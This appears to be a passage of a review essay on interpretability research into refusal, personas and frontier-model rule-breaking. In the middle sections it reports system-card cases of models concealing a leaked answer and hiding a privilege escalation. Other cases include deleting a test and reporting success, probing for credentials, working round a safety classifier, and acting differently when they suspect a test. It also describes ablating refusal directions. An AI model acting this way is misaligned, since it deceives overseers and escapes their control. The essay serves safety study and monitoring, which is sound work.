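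Lindsey and colleagues think that pretraining gives a model features for many particular dangers, and later training combines them into a general category of harmful requests. This would explain how a model can refuse requests about very different dangers without learning a separate rule for each. It would also leave a weak point at the first step, because a model cannot refuse a request as harmful if it has not recognised the danger.

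In another case, a disguised request led Haiku to begin a harmful answer before it had pieced together what the user was asking for. Even then, features that favour grammatical continuity kept the sentence going, and Haiku refused only when it started a new one. So refusal competes with other influences on the next word, and a graph of the first word of an answer may not explain the words that come later.

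In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it made the models rarely refuse harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal across many subjects, but weaker evidence that refusal has only one internal cause, since other directions might have the same effect.

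A year later, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that could control refusal independently, as well as regions of activation space in which any direction had this effect. They also showed that two perpendicular directions may still influence each other when a researcher intervenes, because later layers are nonlinear. The number of perpendicular directions is therefore a poor measure of how many mechanisms there are.

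Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represented the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, two things that the single-direction account combines. Steering towards harmfulness made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while steering towards refusal made them refuse without changing their assessment of the request. Information about harm was clearest at the end of the user's instruction, and information about refusal at the end of the whole prompt. This order fits the path in Haiku, where features for harm come before those for refusal.

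These findings are easier to reconcile if refusal has several stages. Many features can detect particular dangers, and their effects may then converge so that a single direction can largely control refusal. The independent directions suggest that these effects don't fully converge. For monitoring, the distinction between harm and refusal probably matters most, because a model that fails to refuse may still represent the request as harmful, and a monitor that reads only the refusal direction would miss this.

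### Conflicting instructions and personas

A model often receives instructions from more than one source. A company that deploys an assistant usually writes a system prompt, which the model should obey even if a user asks for something else. To do this reliably, the model has to represent who gave each instruction as well as its content.

*Who is In Charge?* describes an attempt to strengthen the system prompt's authority with a steering vector. The vector reliably changed the output, but it boosted whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, whether it came from the system or the user. The vector therefore seems to have increased compliance in general without carrying information about authority. Even that interpretation may be too strong, because random directions also increased compliance. In Heo and colleagues' experiments, random directions reduced compliance,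 so the effect of a random direction in one setting doesn't predict its effect in another.

An instruction can also conflict with the model's own earlier replies. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests this with conversations in which the user asks for a particular behaviour, such as answering in a certain language or playing a persona, but a series of prewritten assistant replies shows a different pattern. The model must either obey the instruction or continue the pattern. The test is behavioural, but it would suit a study of circuits. If instructions and examples depend on different heads, as Davidson and colleagues found, suppressing one set should make the model rely more on the other source.

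Unlike a request for an antonym, a persona instruction affects many answers and seldom determines any particular word. Chen and colleagues studied such instructions in 2025 using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as malice or flattery. When a system prompt encouraged a trait, the activations at the end of the prompt shifted along that trait's direction, and the size of the shift predicted how strongly the trait would appear in the reply. Adding the direction to the activations also produced the trait.

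These results show that a persona's representation is present before the model answers and that changing it affects the answer. They do not show how the system prompt produces the representation, or how the representation produces particular sentences. The same gap exists for the persona features in GPT-4o, although those came from fine-tuning rather than an instruction. It is also unclear what happens inside a model when a persona instruction conflicts with its training to refuse. The model might lose the representation of harm, or keep it and fail to act on it, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

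## What do internal features show when a frontier model breaks rules?

A model may break a rule because the rule prevents it from doing what the user wants, even without a persona instruction or a harmful request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines several such cases. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model in April 2026, and the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The cases came from the model's ordinary training and from Anthropic employees' use of it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, rather than from an experiment that trained it to misbehave.

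The researchers studied early versions of the model using sparse autoencoder features, steering and an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words but can invent details. Anthropic believes the destructive behaviour was much rarer and milder in the final version, and it has not seen the cover-ups there.

### Finding the episodes

Reinforcement learning produces far more transcripts than people can read. To choose among them, the researchers listed concepts that worried them, including deception, distress, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task). They used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for these concepts. For each sampled transcript $T$ and feature $j$, they then computed the feature's highest activation on any token,

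$$m_j(T) = \max_{t \in T} a_j(t),$$

and flagged the transcript if this value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.

Many flagged transcripts were harmless. The model might have been reading about fraud or writing a story about a fraudster. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the transcripts by topic, removed the harmless groups and picked the most worrying of the remaining transcripts for people to read.

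This method searches for misconduct but cannot measure how common it is. If training transcripts resemble the calibration set, each feature will flag about one in a hundred of them even when nothing is wrong. Long transcripts also have more chances to produce one high value. The search cannot find misconduct for which the autoencoder has no feature.

Examining the features revealed behaviour that a reader could easily have missed. In one episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered the idea. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such an episode might teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral ones. The company fixed some of the training problems it found this way but never trained the model directly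 on feature activations. Doing so could teach a model to misbehave without activating the features.

### A leaked answer

In one case, the model's instructions forbade it to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval around the number, writing in its reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

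| What the model was doing | Active features | Examples of the verbalizer's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the search | None of concern | None reported |
| Reacting to the answer | Cheating, having privileged information, a "point of no return" | "I cannot undo seeing this information" |
| Explaining that it was an accident | Rationalising theft, "just following orders" | "argumentative momentum toward self-justification" |
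| Choosing the interval | Avoiding suspicion, strategic manipulation | "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth" |

Anthropic infers that the search was an accident. This inference is reasonable because features for cheating became strongly active later in the same transcript, which shows that the autoencoder could detect them.

The other rows add less evidence than they seem to. The model had already written that the interval should not look implausible, so anyone reading its reasoning could have found the cover-up, and the features may partly reflect those words. The theft feature is active on thieves' excuses but might also be active on sincere ones, so it may not show, as Anthropic infers, that the model regarded its explanation as somewhat disingenuous. Anthropic reports no steering experiment on this transcript, so it is unknown whether any of these features contributed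 to the concealment.

Internal evidence is more useful when it disagrees with what the model writes. In another episode, the model gave itself privileges it was not supposed to have and arranged for the workaround to delete itself afterwards. The reason given in a code comment was to keep later file comparisons clean, which is plausible. But features for strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the clean-up, and the verbalizer's output described this as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

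The active features sometimes seem to conflict with the verbalizer's description. When a safety classifier stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script, the model accepted that the block was right but planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. The verbalizer's output, however, described the plan as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as showing that the model is getting round a check, not that it judges doing so to be wrong. If so, a monitor that relies on these features cannot distinguish deliberate misconduct from an honest mistake about what is allowed.

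The verbalizer's output can also describe something that has no matching feature. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote about being graded, but the verbalizer's output did on about 10% of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The researchers found no feature for graders and suspect that their autoencoder was too small to learn one.

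Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here because its descriptions mentioned grading so often. But those descriptions all came from one transcript, so they are not independent, and the prompt stated where most of the model's reward would come from. The activations could have carried that information without the model using it. Anthropic did not test whether the information affected the model's behavior.

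### Turning a feature up or down

A user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a digitally signed change, but the model did not have the credentials to sign it. When the model reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then looked for credentials in places it had no authority to search. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested the most drastic method.

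Steering this feature in either direction reduced the search for credentials, although its label suggests that turning it up would produce more unsafe behaviour. When the researchers turned the feature down, the model went about the task by ordinary means without considering the search. The model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused when they turned the feature up moderately.

Anthropic also reports, without giving figures, that in some other settings moderate amplification made misconduct more common, while stronger amplification made it less common. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both a forbidden action and its bad connotations, so a small increase in activation makes the action more likely to come up as an option, while a large increase triggers a refusal.

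A simple calculation shows how one feature could produce both patterns. Suppose the model carries out an action only if it considers the action and then does not refuse:

$$P(\text{acts}) = P(\text{considers}) \times \left(1 - P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{considers})\right).$$

The numbers below are invented. They assume that amplification raises both probabilities on the right.

| Amplification | Refuses after considering | Unusual idea: considers | Unusual idea: acts | Obvious idea: considers | Obvious idea: acts |
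| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 20% | 18% | 95% | 86% |
| Moderate | 30% | 60% | 42% | 97% | 68% |
| Strong | 90% | 90% | 9% | 99% | 10% |

Amplification first increases misconduct and then reduces it if the idea would seldom occur to the model unaided, but only reduces it if the model is already likely to consider the idea, because there is little room for an increase. The model was already looking for credentials, which might be why amplification never increased that search, but Anthropic did not test this explanation.

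Anthropic's evidence that the feature has bad connotations is that the ten emotion vectors most similar to it all represent negative, agitated states such as disgust and rage. But the highest cosine similarity is only 0.13, so less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along the closest emotion vector. Although this is probably more than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, it leaves most of the feature unexplained. The refusals are better evidence because they show directly that amplifying the feature can make the model more cautious.

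A feature's label summarises the texts on which the feature is active. The feature's effect depends on how later layers use it, which varies with the context and the strength of the activation. A developer trying to make a model safer could not tell from the label "unsafe and risky code" whether to turn the feature up or down.

### Calm and destructive actions

The emotion vectors also had effects that would not be expected from their names. The researchers made these vectors by comparing activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. They made persona vectors by prompting models to adopt different personalities.

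The researchers then collected real Claude Code sessions in which the model had taken a hard-to-reverse action without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there many times. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them rarer, as did persona vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist".

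Deliberation probably links the emotion vectors to destructive behavior. The model was less destructive when it wrote out its reasoning before acting, and the positive emotion vectors made it do this less often. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions lead the model to act immediately, while negative ones lead it to think first.

Sessions without steering showed the same pattern, which makes the result more convincing than steering alone would. Positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think in similar sessions, and the negative emotion and rigour vectors were less active.

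Negative emotions do not protect against every kind of misconduct, though. When the model repeatedly failed at a task, a vector for desperation became more active, then less active once the model cheated on the test. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the two findings are hard to reconcile if the vectors represent emotions that drive behaviour. They might instead track situations, such as having few options left or having a clear way forward, which people tend to describe in emotional language. That would also explain why "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a personality trait, have the same effect.

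In one of Peiris's main examples, the model had to prove something unprovable. The desperation vector rose while the model tried and fell when it settled on a trivial version of the problem. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers satisfaction with a wrong answer anomalous if the vectors represent emotions. But people are often satisfied with wrong answers, because emotions depend on how someone sees a situation rather than on the facts. The idea that a model responds to its situation is also flexible enough to fit almost any result.

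The test Peiris proposes is more useful than the argument. Anthropic reports SAE features and verbalizer output for the two cover-ups, but no emotion vectors. If these vectors stayed flat while the features for concealment were active, monitoring a model's emotions would miss some of its most worrying behaviour. This result would not show that emotion vectors have no role in destructive actions, where steering clearly had an effect.

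### Tracing misconduct back to training

To find out whether post-training had caused the misconduct, the researchers took flagged transcripts from post-trained versions of Mythos Preview and cut them just before the bad action. They then had both the base model and the final model continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and showed overeager behaviour more often than the base model, but deceived and took destructive actions slightly less often.

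The comparison is somewhat biased against post-training, because every transcript came from a post-trained version that had misbehaved at that point. The base model's results are also hard to interpret, because a base model continues whatever text it receives and the transcripts may already have contained subtle signs of misconduct.

Anthropic could seldom trace these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a feature often changed during post-training, so a rise in the feature's activity did not have a fixed meaning. How strongly a feature affected behaviour also had no clear relationship to how much its activity had changed. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases or commands worked better, because it found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour. Some of the misconduct may therefore come from specific learned habits rather than a general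 change inside the model.

This limits how useful features are for monitoring. If a feature's effect can change during training, researchers have to measure that effect again for each new version of the model, even when the same texts still activate the feature.

### Suspecting a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic calls evaluation awareness verbalized if the model mentions the test, latent if its activations suggest that it has recognised one, and unverbalized if it is latent but not verbalized. For Mythos Preview, the researchers looked for latent awareness in automated audits, in which another model plays the user and invents the situation. They excluded scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They applied the verbalizer to the punctuation mark just before each of Mythos Preview's replies and had a language model judge whether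 the verbalizer's description referred to a test.

Of the replies, 83.0% showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, which the model usually did not mention. In one audit, a customer of a fictional credit union hinted at suicidal thoughts. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as someone who might be in distress, but the verbalizer's output described "an AI safety test scenario". Awareness was particularly common in scenarios about shutdown or highly autonomous agents, although the model's alignment scores there were not obviously different.

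In about 2,700 replies from real Claude Code sessions, the researchers found latent awareness of being tested in only seven (roughly 0.3%) and no verbalized awareness. This suggests the verbalizer does not indiscriminately report suspicions of testing. But most coding sessions are unlike a dramatic audit, and Anthropic notes that real situations with higher stakes might produce more false suspicions.

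As a second measure, the researchers built a probe from prompts that differed in whether they described the situation as a test. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of them must often be detecting something other than suspicion of a test. Cases that both flag strongly are more credible, but they do not make the 7.6% figure more accurate.

To see whether the model's awareness of being tested or monitored affected its behaviour, the researchers subtracted three vectors from its activations. These vectors represented recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting them moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits. The increase was largest for helping users with harmful requests and small for deception, where no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.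 Even with the vectors subtracted, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

Vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving or leaving, had smaller effects, so disturbing the activations does not fully explain the increase. But detecting that a situation looks staged may be part of detecting a user's attempt to manipulate the model, so suppressing it could make the model easier to exploit in real conversations as well as in tests. The increase therefore does not establish that the model had behaved well because it detected signs of being watched.

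More worryingly, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens study that mainly examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that removing representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The two results are compatible, because a large effect in a few audits may change the average across many audits only moderately.

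Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a similar experiment with more serious side effects. Suppressing the vectors increased deception, omissions and help with misuse, and the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but ignored it in its answer. But steering also made its output worse overall, and the unrelated vectors changed its behaviour in the same direction, though less. Some of the extra misconduct may therefore have occurred because steering damaged the model, rather than because it made the model less suspicious.

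For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also built more realistic audits from real Claude Code sessions. About 30% of these scored at or below the median real session on the evaluation-awareness probes. The figure would be about 50% if the probes scored audits and real sessions alike, so the realistic audits reduced the difference but did not remove it.

### Later models

Anthropic continued to monitor features while it trained Opus 4.8. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training. For both models, it also had a Claude-based investigator use interpretability tools to look for places where the model's activations contradicted its written reasoning.

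In both investigations, the model described an image that was not there. In Opus 4.8, a "missing attachment" feature was active, but the written reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing. In Mythos 5, the verbalizer repeatedly described the answer as a fabrication. These cases are easier to interpret than a general "deception" feature because the researchers could check that there was no image. They suggest that each model represented a fact that contradicted its answer, though Anthropic says such dishonesty need not be strategic. Opus 4.8 also had a "not legitimate" feature that was active when it abandoned a correct claim because the user disagreed.

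Labels were still a poor guide to what the model was doing. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 copied from a reference solution and presented its choices as ordinary good engineering. In another case, Mythos 5 stopped searching after one attempt, although it had been told to search exhaustively. The verbalizer's output referred to running out of tokens, but the model had 2.43 million left. Anthropic suggests that this mistaken association partly caused the early stop, but reports no intervention on this transcript to test that.

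Anthropic also measured how often models represent a grader during training without mentioning one. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the training of Opus 4.8 and ran the verbalizer on fifty random tokens in each. In about 5% of episodes, it found signs of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. In about 0.5% of all episodes, it found signs that the model was adapting its work to exploit the grader. Anthropic does not consider these figures precise.

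In a version of Mythos 5, the verbalizer's output sometimes described the model as considering how a grader would interpret its actions. This happened almost entirely in coding environments that the researchers had classed as high-risk for grader exploitation. They found evidence that awareness of the grader affected some of the model's behaviour there, mainly superficial communication habits.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 states in its summary that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive. The evidence supports only the more cautious version in the detailed analysis, where Anthropic warns that a verbalizer's description shows at most that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

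The dramatic cases are also very rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored in internal use. It did so to finish the user's task. The published transcripts are therefore examples of what can happen inside a model when it breaks a rule, and they were selected partly because their features were unusually active.

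### Who checks the developers

Anthropic produced all of these system cards about its own models. OpenAI also studied its own model when it examined persona features in GPT-4o. Outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute contributed to the assessments of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic lists their work under behavioural evidence, separately from its analyses of model internals.

Peiris's analysis and the LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* both use the published results and include no new experiments. The post objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test. Agreement among them may only reflect a shared assumption.

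This objection applies to much of the internal evidence too. Claude models sort the flagged transcripts and interpret the verbalizer's descriptions, and the verbalizer for Mythos Preview was an earlier version of that model. If these models all tend to misread the same kinds of text as staged tests or signs of dishonest motives, adding another Claude-based judge will not reveal the mistake. Outsiders with access to the activations could check the verbalizer by planting known concepts, as Viswanath did.

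## How far do the findings hold beyond the cases studied?

Most findings about internal mechanisms rest on a few prompts, one model and one method, often used by the team that invented it. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku existence proofs, because each shows that a mechanism operates in one setting but not how common it is. Their published graphs come from the prompts on which the method worked well, about a quarter of those tried.

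### One feature in many texts

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues looked for other texts that activate this feature and found some that require addition but don't write it out as a sum. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and Haiku had to predict that it ended at minute 45.

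The feature was also active in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku changed the year to 1998. The graph for this citation contained five features that also appeared in the arithmetic graphs, along with features for when a journal began.

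This is good evidence that Haiku reuses one step of its arithmetic in very different texts. But the researchers intervened on only one citation, and they found the other examples by looking where the feature was already active, so they cannot tell how often Haiku adds such numbers without the feature. They also do not know how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

A feature's effect can also depend on context. In the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4+5 promote the answer "9", but they also feed into the calculation that gives 27. Features for the type of expression help Haiku treat 9 as an intermediate result.

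The comparison across languages gave a more mixed result. Lindsey and colleagues used prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The groups of features they labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active in every language and still matter more in some than in others. Pruning may exaggerate the difference, since a feature just above the threshold in one graph can fall just below it in another.

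The interventions suggest that the languages share more than the figure of 10 implies. In each of the three languages, synonym features taken from an English prompt began to change the answer at about four times their normal activation. Features for heat, also taken from an English prompt, made Haiku give the opposite of "hot" in the right language.

To look beyond antonyms, the researchers took paragraphs on many subjects and their translations. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active anywhere in two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

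$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measured how many features were active in both a paragraph and its translation, and compared this with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers. The overlap was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French. This test covers far more text than the attribution graphs do, but it shows only that the same features are active in both languages, not that they have the same effects.

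Lindsey and colleagues tested refusal more broadly, making graphs for 200 varied harmful requests. They found several dozen features that were consistently influential when Haiku refused. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than the graph for bleach and ammonia alone, although a feature's influence in a graph is still a prediction about its influence in the original model.

Their medical examples show how much the clarity of a graph can vary between similar prompts. In one, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. In the graph, the path to this suggestion passed through features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disorders,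 which it had also represented.

In another case, a man had signs of heart failure and Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart promoted this answer, but they received only weak input from his listed symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether Haiku was comparing the two diagnoses.

### Other wordings of the same task

Changing a prompt's wording can also test whether researchers have described a circuit correctly. When Wang and colleagues repeated both names in the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 77% of the time, which is better than an algorithm that looks for the repeated name should do.

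*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2024 study, examined prompts of this kind and found that GPT-2 small reused all the circuit's components and only added connections that bring them input. The circuit worked even on prompts where the proposed algorithm should have failed, because of a mechanism that was not in the original account. The list of components therefore held up better than the description of what they do.

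Automatic discovery methods are less stable. *Certified Circuits* notes that a standard method returned markedly different circuits for paraphrased prompts. The model may have used different components for each wording, or the method may have picked different members of a set of interchangeable components. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by measuring how faithful a circuit found with one wording is when tested on another.

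Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) made a similar comparison between tasks in *Circuit Compositions*. They identified circuits for ten operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing a string, in a transformer trained on such operations. Circuits for similar operations shared many components and partly worked on each other's tasks. They could also combine circuits to perform more complex operations. But a model trained only to edit strings may be more orderly than a general language model.

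Attribution graphs can understate how similarly a model processes two prompts. Transcoder features are often so narrow that the same mechanism can appear as different features in each prompt. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generalisation they measured as a lower bound.

### Other models and stages of training

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for several simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes learned the tasks, and developed the types of attention head behind them, after similar amounts of training text. Sometimes one head stopped performing a function and another took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Someone monitoring a single head could therefore lose track of a mechanism that still existed.

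Researchers have since repeated some of the Haiku experiments on open models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint report that includes a graph of Gemma 2 2B completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". As in Haiku, which was given a differently worded prompt, features for Texas led to features for saying "Austin", and other paths went straight from Dallas to the answer.

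*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* adds support from a Llama model, without using a transcoder. It identifies small sets of neurons that carry out steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. This makes it less likely that the intermediate step is an artefact of replacing the MLP layers.

Other findings have generalized less well to other models. Most open models failed the line-break test of planning that Gemma 3 27B passed, and outside researchers disagreed about whether the J-space has the same layers in open models as in Claude. Differences in size, training data or post-training could explain these failures. Researchers would need to compare models that differ in only one of these respects to find out which matters.

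Small models also limit what a replication can test. The joint report acknowledges that the behaviours studied in them are often less interesting than Haiku's. For example, Llama 3.2 1B has features that represent where a clause ends, which it uses to interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The fragment could mean that the suspect changed the file, or that the suspect changed, with "the file" as the subject of the next clause. Intervening on the features altered how the model continued the sentence. This shows that the features have a causal effect, but it is little evidence of how a model would hide a goal over a long task.

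### Repeating circuit tracing

The most informative replications use a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) uses one such task, in which GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

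The Goodfire team trained its own cross-layer transcoder (CLT), with about 590,000 features, and made a graph for the sentence about 1711. The team then selected the most influential features and measured their contribution to each possible year in about 100 sentences with different starting years. If feature $f$ reads at layer $\ell_f$, its contribution to the score of year $t$ is

$$\left(a_f \sum_{\ell \ge \ell_f} W_{dec,f}^{\ell}\right)^{\top} u_t,$$

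where $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $W_{dec,f}^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $u_t$ is the direction that raises the score of $t$.

Several features favoured larger numbers, as the earlier neurons did. But the highest-ranking feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted numbers above 60 whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 for a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the war began between 1706 and 1714, and a third only for 1711. One influential feature promoted small numbers, which is usually wrong for this task. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons".

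Goodfire's results are evidence that CLTs find relevant features without anyone specifying what to look for, but weaker evidence that one graph reveals the general rule. The team chose the features using the year 1711, so a graph for 1745 would probably contain other narrow features, and combining many graphs might give a cleaner circuit. The team also selected features with clear or interesting interpretations and measured each feature's direct contribution in isolation, without intervening on GPT-2.

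The joint report raises the same problem for addition. It describes an attribution graph as an execution trace, which records how a model computes one sum rather than how it adds in general. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show a collection of features for particular combinations of digits.

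Both accounts could be partly right. A transcoder isn't trained to preserve the shape formed by all the numbers together, so it could break a helix into many small pieces that each look like an entry in a table. The table account would then predict the effect of changing a digit but misdescribe how the model organises numbers. The accounts also come from different models, so the methods may not explain all of the disagreement.

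Another experiment from the joint report shows that a substitute model can become better at imitating the original's output without becoming easier to explain. The researchers trained transcoders for GPT-2 further to bring the substitute's probabilities closer to the original's. The difference, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on an answer a graph traces to the prompt rather than to error nodes, also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

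These studies show that other teams can build the tools and get sensible graphs, though the joint report was not fully independent because members of the original Anthropic team worked on it. It also found that error nodes often block the important circuits, as in the Haiku study.

The table compares some of the main claims. "Path, in part" means that researchers traced some of the steps and tested them by intervention.

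| Claim | Model | Prompts behind the result | Evidence | Replication by others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model identifies a state before naming its capital | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One main prompt, with several swaps | Path, in part | Similar steps in smaller open models |
| An addition feature also works in citations | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One citation tested by intervention | Path, in part | None known |
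| The model prepares a rhyme at the line break | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One couplet traced, 25 poems steered | Path, in part | Supported in Gemma 3 27B, but not in most open models tested |
| Familiar names suppress "can't answer" features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Four main questions | Path, in part | Related features in Gemma 2, with different effects |
| A few attention heads can reverse an instructed lie | Llama 2 70B Chat | 50 statements to select the heads, others to test them | Effect | Related result in Llama 3.1 8B |
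| Concepts in the J-space affect answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 questions in the main swap test | Effect | Mixed results on open models |
| Reward-bias features influence several behaviours | Anthropic's reward-pleasing model | 100 short messages, three traced conversations | Path, in part | None known |
| A persona feature affects misalignment | GPT-4o | 44 test questions | Effect | Similar effects in four open-weight models |
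| Features for concealment are active during cover-ups | Early Claude Mythos Preview | Individual transcripts | Presence | Not possible without access to the model |

A replication may support only part of a claim. For example, the Gemma 2 features support only part of the claim about Haiku's refusal circuit. The claims about concealment in a recent frontier model have the weakest evidence in the table, partly because outsiders cannot run the experiments.

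### Random networks and simple probes

A feature that people can label may not reflect anything the model has learned. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Automated ratings of the features' interpretability were about the same as for trained transformers.

A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on one word and easy to label. Good interpretability scores therefore do not show that a model has learned the labelled concepts. Features that control a learned behaviour are harder to dismiss, because a random network has no learned behaviour. For instance, it does not decline questions about unknown people, so a "can't answer" feature would have nothing to control.

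SAEs have also been disappointing in practical comparisons. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested them as inputs to simple classifiers on more than 100 datasets. The tests included conditions where sparse features might be expected to help, such as few examples or incorrect labels. SAE features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

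Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this was mostly false, and that SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features for known and unknown names. When researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead of using SAEs.

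Other results show the same division. SAE features helped reveal misconduct by Mythos Preview that a reader could have missed, but they were no better than ordinary activations in a benchmark for locating a value that researchers had specified in advance. The fact that SAEs classify less accurately than a probe is therefore a poor reason to stop using them for exploration, though it is evidence against the hope that their features are generally cleaner versions of the model's own concepts.

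### Understanding or usefulness

Partly because of these results, the DeepMind team stopped trying to explain completely how a network works. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team now focuses on problems relevant to safety and tests its methods on measurable "proxy tasks". These tasks stand in for goals that nobody can measure yet, such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. The team tries simple methods first and uses complicated ones only if those fail.

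The main example is an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

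The researchers got this result without knowing how Sonnet recognises a test. But steering can change behaviour by disrupting a model, as the unrelated vectors did in Opus 4.8. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such side effects are hard to rule out. The team also warns that a proxy task can reward the wrong method, such as a lie detector that catches only explicit plans to lie.

The team lists several reasons to doubt that researchers will soon explain a frontier model completely. SAEs still reconstruct activations with substantial errors, backup components obscure the effects of ablations, and agents make long series of decisions that depend on tool results and earlier outputs. The team does not rule out success or call for an end to attempts at complete explanation, but wants researchers to judge such work by what it helps them do.

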